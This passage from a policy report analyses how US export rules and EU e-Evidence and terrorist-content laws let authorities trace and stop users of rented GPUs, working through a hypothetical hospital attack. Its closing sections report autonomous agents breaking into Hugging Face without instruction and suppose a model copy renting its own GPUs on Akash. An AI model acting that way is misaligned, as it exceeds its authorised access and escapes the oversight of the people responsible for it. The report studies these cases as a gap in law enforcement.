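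This comes closer to identifying users than the November rule does, because officials receive names before the chips leave the United States. But the exporter draws up the list when it applies, and the buyer's customers may be different a year later. A company on the list may also have its own customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips or for what, so sales to China will also help prohibited military users. The argument is strongest for chips in China, where a US agency can hardly send inspectors unannounced. In Malaysia or Japan, BIS has more leverage over the company renting out the chips, because that company will want to buy more.

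### Parentage, jobs and deadlines

The November rule makes supply depend on who owns the customer. Of the four kinds of identity a seller may have on record, it mainly concerns the ultimate parent, which sellers rarely look for in ordinary business. It covers computing power provided "for" a Chinese-owned company as well as to one, so it applies if an Irish company rents 1,000 H100s and gives the login to a laboratory in Beijing. But a search of the Irish company's ownership would not reveal the laboratory, and the chips' owner would probably discover the arrangement only by accident.

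BIS's description of the rule includes no duty to link a running job to a person, answer an investigator within a set time, or stop anything on request. The deadlines concern licenses and shipments. Chips already in transit on November 19 can complete their journey by December 21, 2026 if they meet certain conditions. Data centers with existing Chinese-owned customers have until February 17, 2027. A customer who attacks a hospital on November 20 can keep running the same job throughout that 90-day period without putting anyone in breach of this rule.

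One exception depends on what the machines are doing. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, don't count, because BIS considers them less of a threat. ByteDance's TikTok runs on such a system, so the exception could matter a lot to the largest Chinese customers. To rely on it, a data center has to know that the GPUs are running recommendations and not training a language model, but it normally can't look inside customers' jobs. It could compare power and network readings with those of known jobs, as *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests, or take the customer's word. A customer could also run recommendations during the day and train a model at night on the same machines.

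The rule gives an owner that finds it has crossed the threshold without a license a reason to cut off a customer entirely, or to reduce that customer's compute enough to get back below 12 million TPP. The lease may not allow this. Terms like those OpenAI got from CoreWeave let the owner interrupt service on a binding demand from a regulator that oversees it, but the parties could disagree about whether a general regulation is such a demand. New leases will presumably address this explicitly.

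The rule may still make tracing easier as a side effect. An owner that has to know the parent company of each large user will need its resellers to disclose their customers, which will create records that others could later request. Those records will cover customers who rent hundreds of GPUs. The rule gives a reseller with a thousand customers renting one container each little reason to learn more about them, unless the Chinese-owned customers together reach 12 million TPP.

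BIS could go further without a new rule by attaching conditions to individual licenses. It could require the data center to keep a current list of large remote users and a contact who can stop a single job at any hour. It already requires a similar list for H200s sold to China.

### Sellers go further than the rule

Some companies that sell Nvidia chips have refused to supply neoclouds if any of the resulting capacity will go to Chinese companies, as Stan reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). The claim comes from two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, and Nvidia did not immediately comment. Nvidia's own earlier limit was much looser, barring sales to customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

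A neocloud with 10,000 H100s could have rented out 5,000 to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, and about 760 at one site under the new rule without a license. Under the sellers' condition, it can't rent them any. A complete ban is also easier to check, because a seller can ask the neocloud to promise it has no Chinese customers, without doing calculations about linked sites. But the neocloud loses customers it could legally serve. If it depends on such a seller, it also has a reason not to look too closely at a customer that says it is Singaporean, though the condition may be a contract term, which would put the neocloud in breach if the customer was found to be Chinese.

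Thousands of Nvidia B300s have come up for resale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Data centers in Asia are looking for American customers instead, and B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. Stan reported that figure only a week after the rule took effect, so part of the fall may have had causes other than the rule.

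SemiAnalysis, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That is about half of the neocloud market's 2025 revenue, although contracts often run for several years and a delayed deal may still go ahead. Owners will rent some of the machines to tenants who are easier to identify. Other machines may go to brokers, whose deals can add another company between the owner and the user.

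### Objections from lawyers, industry and China

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such texts.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule is just as binding, but BIS will have to answer companies' questions about terms it did not draft, such as "linked". The rule was already in force when the comment period opened.

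Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments with remote Chinese users "significant but contestable". Operators could point out that BIS had told the industry in opinions since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was outside its rules. BIS could reply that those opinions concerned only the service, and that supplying the chips to a Chinese-owned company, or on its behalf, had needed a license since 2023. A data center's liability for rentals before November 2026 may depend on which argument a court accepts.

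Foreign governments may also object to the method. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and will consider import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status under US export rules for those countries. Malaysia would then have to police who logs in to private companies' machines on its territory to enforce US export policy, or risk its supply of chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer defended the measures as a way to close off indirect access, citing smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote use of data centers in other countries.

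China has threatened countermeasures. If it barred Chinese companies from disclosing their ownership to foreign data center operators, an operator in Johor could not complete the checks that the rule requires. The operator would probably turn those companies away or rent to them through an intermediary whose documents would pass the checks.

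## EU orders that must be answered within hours

The American rules set deadlines for licenses, reports and shipments, but not for telling an investigator who is using a machine. Two EU laws set deadlines much closer to what a victim needs. Since August 18, 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country order a service provider in another to hand over a customer's details within 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency. A 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives hosting services one hour to take down material after receiving an order.

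A German prosecutor who wanted records from an Irish company used to need the help of Irish authorities. The preamble to the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543*, notes that this often took so long that follow-up leads had disappeared.

### What police can ask for

A production order requires a provider to hand over data, and a preservation order requires it to keep the data. Subscriber data, which are the easiest to get, include the customer's name, address, email, phone number, payment details, and the type and duration of the service. Police can get IP addresses, port numbers and times on the same terms if they need them only to identify a user. A public prosecutor can order the production of any of these data for any criminal offense.

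A judge must issue or approve an order for the contents of a container, or for traffic data that police want for purposes other than identifying the user. The offense must also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on computer systems.

An order covers only what the provider has stored when the order arrives. Providers don't have to collect names, keep logs or decrypt anything. Vast.ai would therefore have little to hand over about a renter who paid in crypto.

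### An emergency order, step by step

Police normally need a prosecutor or judge to approve an order before they send it. In an emergency, they can order subscriber or identifying data without prior approval if they can't get approval in time and their national law allows the same in a domestic case. They must then seek approval within 48 hours. If they don't get it, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use.

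The order goes to an office or legal representative that the provider has appointed in the EU to receive it. If nobody there reacts in time, police can send it to any other office or representative the provider has in the EU.

The definition of an emergency is narrow. In the final text published by the Council of the EU, a threat to critical infrastructure counts only if the disruption would itself imminently endanger someone's life, physical integrity or safety, including through serious harm to basic supplies or to the core functions of the state. An attack that shuts down a hospital would normally qualify, but the theft of a company's source code would not. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026), a law firm's guide for American providers, describes an emergency more broadly, as an imminent threat to a person or to critical infrastructure.

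| Step | Ordinary case | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Provider hands over subscriber data | 10 days | 8 hours |
| Provider's country objects to an order for traffic or content data | 10 days, during which the provider normally waits | 96 hours, by which time the provider may have handed over the data |
| Police or prosecutor answer a provider that says the order is unclear | 5 days | 5 days |
| Provider's country decides whether to enforce an order the provider hasn't obeyed | 5 working days | 5 working days |

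An emergency doesn't speed up every step, as the last two rows show. If an order is missing a detail, the provider can ask for clarification, and the 8 hours don't run until it gets an answer. A provider that refuses must explain why, and the issuing authority can then set a new deadline or ask the provider's country to enforce the order. The enforcing authority has five working days to decide, then formally demands compliance, and the provider can still object. A fine follows only if the provider disobeys after that. An uncooperative provider can therefore take more than a week to answer an 8-hour order.

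Member states must allow fines of up to 2% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. That would be a serious threat to a large cloud company, but for a reseller with revenue of €1 million the maximum would be €20,000.

### Which company has to answer

Under EU data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A production order normally goes to the service provider that is the controller.

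Each seller in a rental chain decides what to record about its own customers, so each is presumably the controller of its own customer list. In the generic chain, the neocloud would have to produce the reseller's details, and the reseller would have to produce the consultancy's. Vast.ai would have to produce the renter's account records. The student in Brno stores the renter's files but has no account records.

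Police can go directly to a processor if they can't identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if approaching the controller might harm the investigation. For example, if they suspect that a reseller is working with the attacker, they could order the cloud company that hosts the reseller's customer database to hand it over and not tell the reseller. But the database probably counts as content when the cloud company holds it, so the order would need a judge's approval first, even in an emergency. If the reseller had encrypted the database, the police might receive a file they couldn't read.

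Preservation orders can go to a processor without meeting those conditions. They last 60 days, can be extended by 30, and are useful against a marketplace that deletes renters' data when their credit runs out.

The Regulation excludes financial services, including banks and payment companies. This is a large gap for GPU rentals, because police have to use slower channels to get a cardholder's name.

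### Does renting out GPUs count?

The Regulation covers companies and individuals that offer storage or other data processing to users in the EU, if storing data is "a defining component" of the service. The preamble defines this as an essential part and gives hosting through cloud computing as an example.

Most GPU clouds probably meet this test. Training a model requires disk space for the data and the results, and Vast.ai keeps a renter's files even when the container is stopped. A company could argue that customers pay for computation and that the storage is incidental. That argument is stronger for an inference service that deletes each request after answering it. It might also work for an owner that leases out bare-metal servers, since the tenant manages the disks. No known court ruling has decided the question.

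A non-EU company is covered if it has an office in the EU, has a significant number of users there, or aims its activities at an EU country. Having a website that people in the EU can open isn't enough. Given the size of its customer base, Vast.ai very likely has enough EU users to be covered.

An Akash provider in Germany could also qualify, because the Regulation applies to individuals and the provider rents storage to anyone whose rental order it accepts. But the office that receives EU orders must have legal personality, and a hobbyist who rents out one server in his own name may not have one. Apart from any connection logs he kept, his answer would also add little to what the public ledger shows. The company behind Akash's Console would be a more useful source on customers who sign in there, if it has enough users in the EU to be covered.

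### One hour for terrorist content

Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), an authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove terrorist content or block access to it throughout the EU. The service must comply within one hour of receiving the order. Before an authority sends a service its first order, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours ahead, except in an emergency. The order must give the exact web address of the material. If the service can't comply for technical reasons beyond its control, the hour starts when the obstacle is gone.

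An authority in the service's home country can review an order from abroad within 72 hours, and the service must be able to restore the material if the order was wrong. The service therefore removes the material before the review. This is possible because a removed page is easy to restore, whereas a training run stopped before saving its progress loses that progress.

The law applies to services that store material and make it available to the public at the direct request of the person who supplied it. Its preamble excludes cloud infrastructure ordered by anyone other than that person, such as the servers a social network rents to run its site. eucrim's *Regulation Addressing the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Passed* also places cloud infrastructure outside the law in principle. A GPU owner that leases servers to a reseller is therefore almost certainly exempt.

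The law could cover a marketplace or an Akash provider in the unusual case where a renter used a container to publish bomb-making instructions on a public website, because the renter would have asked for the hosting directly. The provider might be unable to remove one page without entering the container, so it would probably have to stop the whole container within the hour. It wouldn't need to know who the renter was. The law wouldn't cover a container that attacks other computers, because it publishes nothing.

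### Voluntary disclosure in the United States

The nearest American equivalent is an exception in the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts what providers can disclose to the government. A provider may disclose a customer's messages and records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure. Disclosure is voluntary, with no deadline and no penalty for declining. The Act covers "computer storage or processing services" offered to the public, so GPU rental fits its definition more easily than the EU's.

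An American provider could answer voluntarily in minutes, well within the EU's 8-hour deadline, or it could require a subpoena or warrant. According to the preamble to the e-Evidence Regulation, certain providers outside the EU also accept direct requests from European authorities for non-content data.

American companies that serve EU customers are now subject to both systems. Judge-Raza warns that handing over the contents of communications under an EU order may conflict with the Stored Communications Act. A provider can object on these grounds within 10 days. If the issuing authority insists, the order is on hold until a court in that authority's country decides. The Regulation sets no deadline for the court. An order for a name and address is much less likely to raise this conflict.

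### A hospital in Hamburg

In a hypothetical case, an attacker shuts down a Hamburg hospital's patient records system, and surgeons start to postpone operations. The attack comes from a server owned by a Finnish neocloud, which rents it to an Irish reseller. The reseller's customer is an American startup that lets its own customers run containers, and the attacker is one of them.

The German police treat this as an emergency. Suppose each company takes its full 8 hours to answer, and the police then need two hours to prepare the next order.

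| Company | What its answer contains | Latest answer, in hours after the first order arrives | Latest answer with ordinary 10-day orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish neocloud | The reseller's details | 8 | Day 10 |
| Irish reseller | The startup's details | 18 | Day 20 |
| American startup, if it has an EU representative | The attacker's account | 28 | Day 30 |
| American startup, if the Regulation doesn't cover it | The attacker's account, if it agrees to help | No limit | No limit |

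The delays add up as in any other chain, but here each has a maximum, at least on paper. The police could have the attacker's account details before their 48 hours to seek approval of the first order run out. If a judge then rejects that order, it isn't clear whether the police could keep using what they got from the later orders.

None of these orders would stop the attack. An emergency order has to explain the emergency, so the neocloud could act early and block the server's traffic to the hospital. But it has to keep the order confidential, so it can't simply forward the order to Ireland and ask for the container to be stopped. The police would have to contact the reseller themselves. They could also ask every company they reach to preserve its records, whether or not it is willing to disclose them.

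If the startup has no EU representative and doesn't want to help, the police know after 18 hours which company to pursue but may need months to get the user's name through American authorities.

### How fast providers answer in practice

The Regulation is too new for reliable figures. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reported in late September that authorities had begun sending orders, while some countries were still adopting the laws needed to apply the Regulation. France was one of them. *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (Loupia, 2026) reported that German and Italian judges could already use the new orders but French judges couldn't. The company in Lyon from the Vast.ai example would therefore have had to wait for the French legislature to act. Denmark doesn't take part in the Regulation.

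Portugal published its law two days after the start date and gave providers six months to appoint someone to receive orders, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). The duty to answer already applies, but authorities need someone to send the orders to.

In *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*, a talk for people who run networks and hosting services, Handsche (2026) noted that the provider may have already deleted the logs. Small marketplaces also probably don't have anyone on duty at night to read an order.

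Eurojust's *Factsheet on the Status of Electronic Evidence* (2025) reports that emergency requests from EU authorities to eight large online companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok, rose from 2,657 in 2018 to 28,608 in 2024. These figures don't include response times, and most of the companies don't rent out GPUs. Member states must now record the average time taken to answer orders, with separate figures for emergencies. The Commission's first compiled report is probably due in June 2028.

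### Crimes that have already happened

Both laws depend on what somebody has done, and neither mentions AI. A production order requires a criminal case about a specific offense that has already taken place. If a copy of an open-weight model rented and paid for its own GPU on Akash, police could use an order to find out who had launched it only if they were investigating a crime. They couldn't use one to check whether a large training run was dangerous.

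The 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have met the requirement of a crime more easily, since somebody had apparently broken into the company's systems. But nobody's life was at risk, so the 10-day limit would have applied. If the Regulation had been in force and a prosecutor had sent Modal an order on July 13, the day Hugging Face removed the intruder, Modal could have answered as late as July 23, two days after OpenAI publicly identified its models. Even then, Modal's answer would have identified only its hijacked customer.

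Autonomous agents raise a further difficulty, because breaking into a computer is generally a crime only if a person does it intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Police can start an investigation without knowing this, since a human intruder is the obvious suspect. But evidence that an agent acted without anyone's intent may weaken both the criminal case and the legal basis for further orders, even if the agent is still running.
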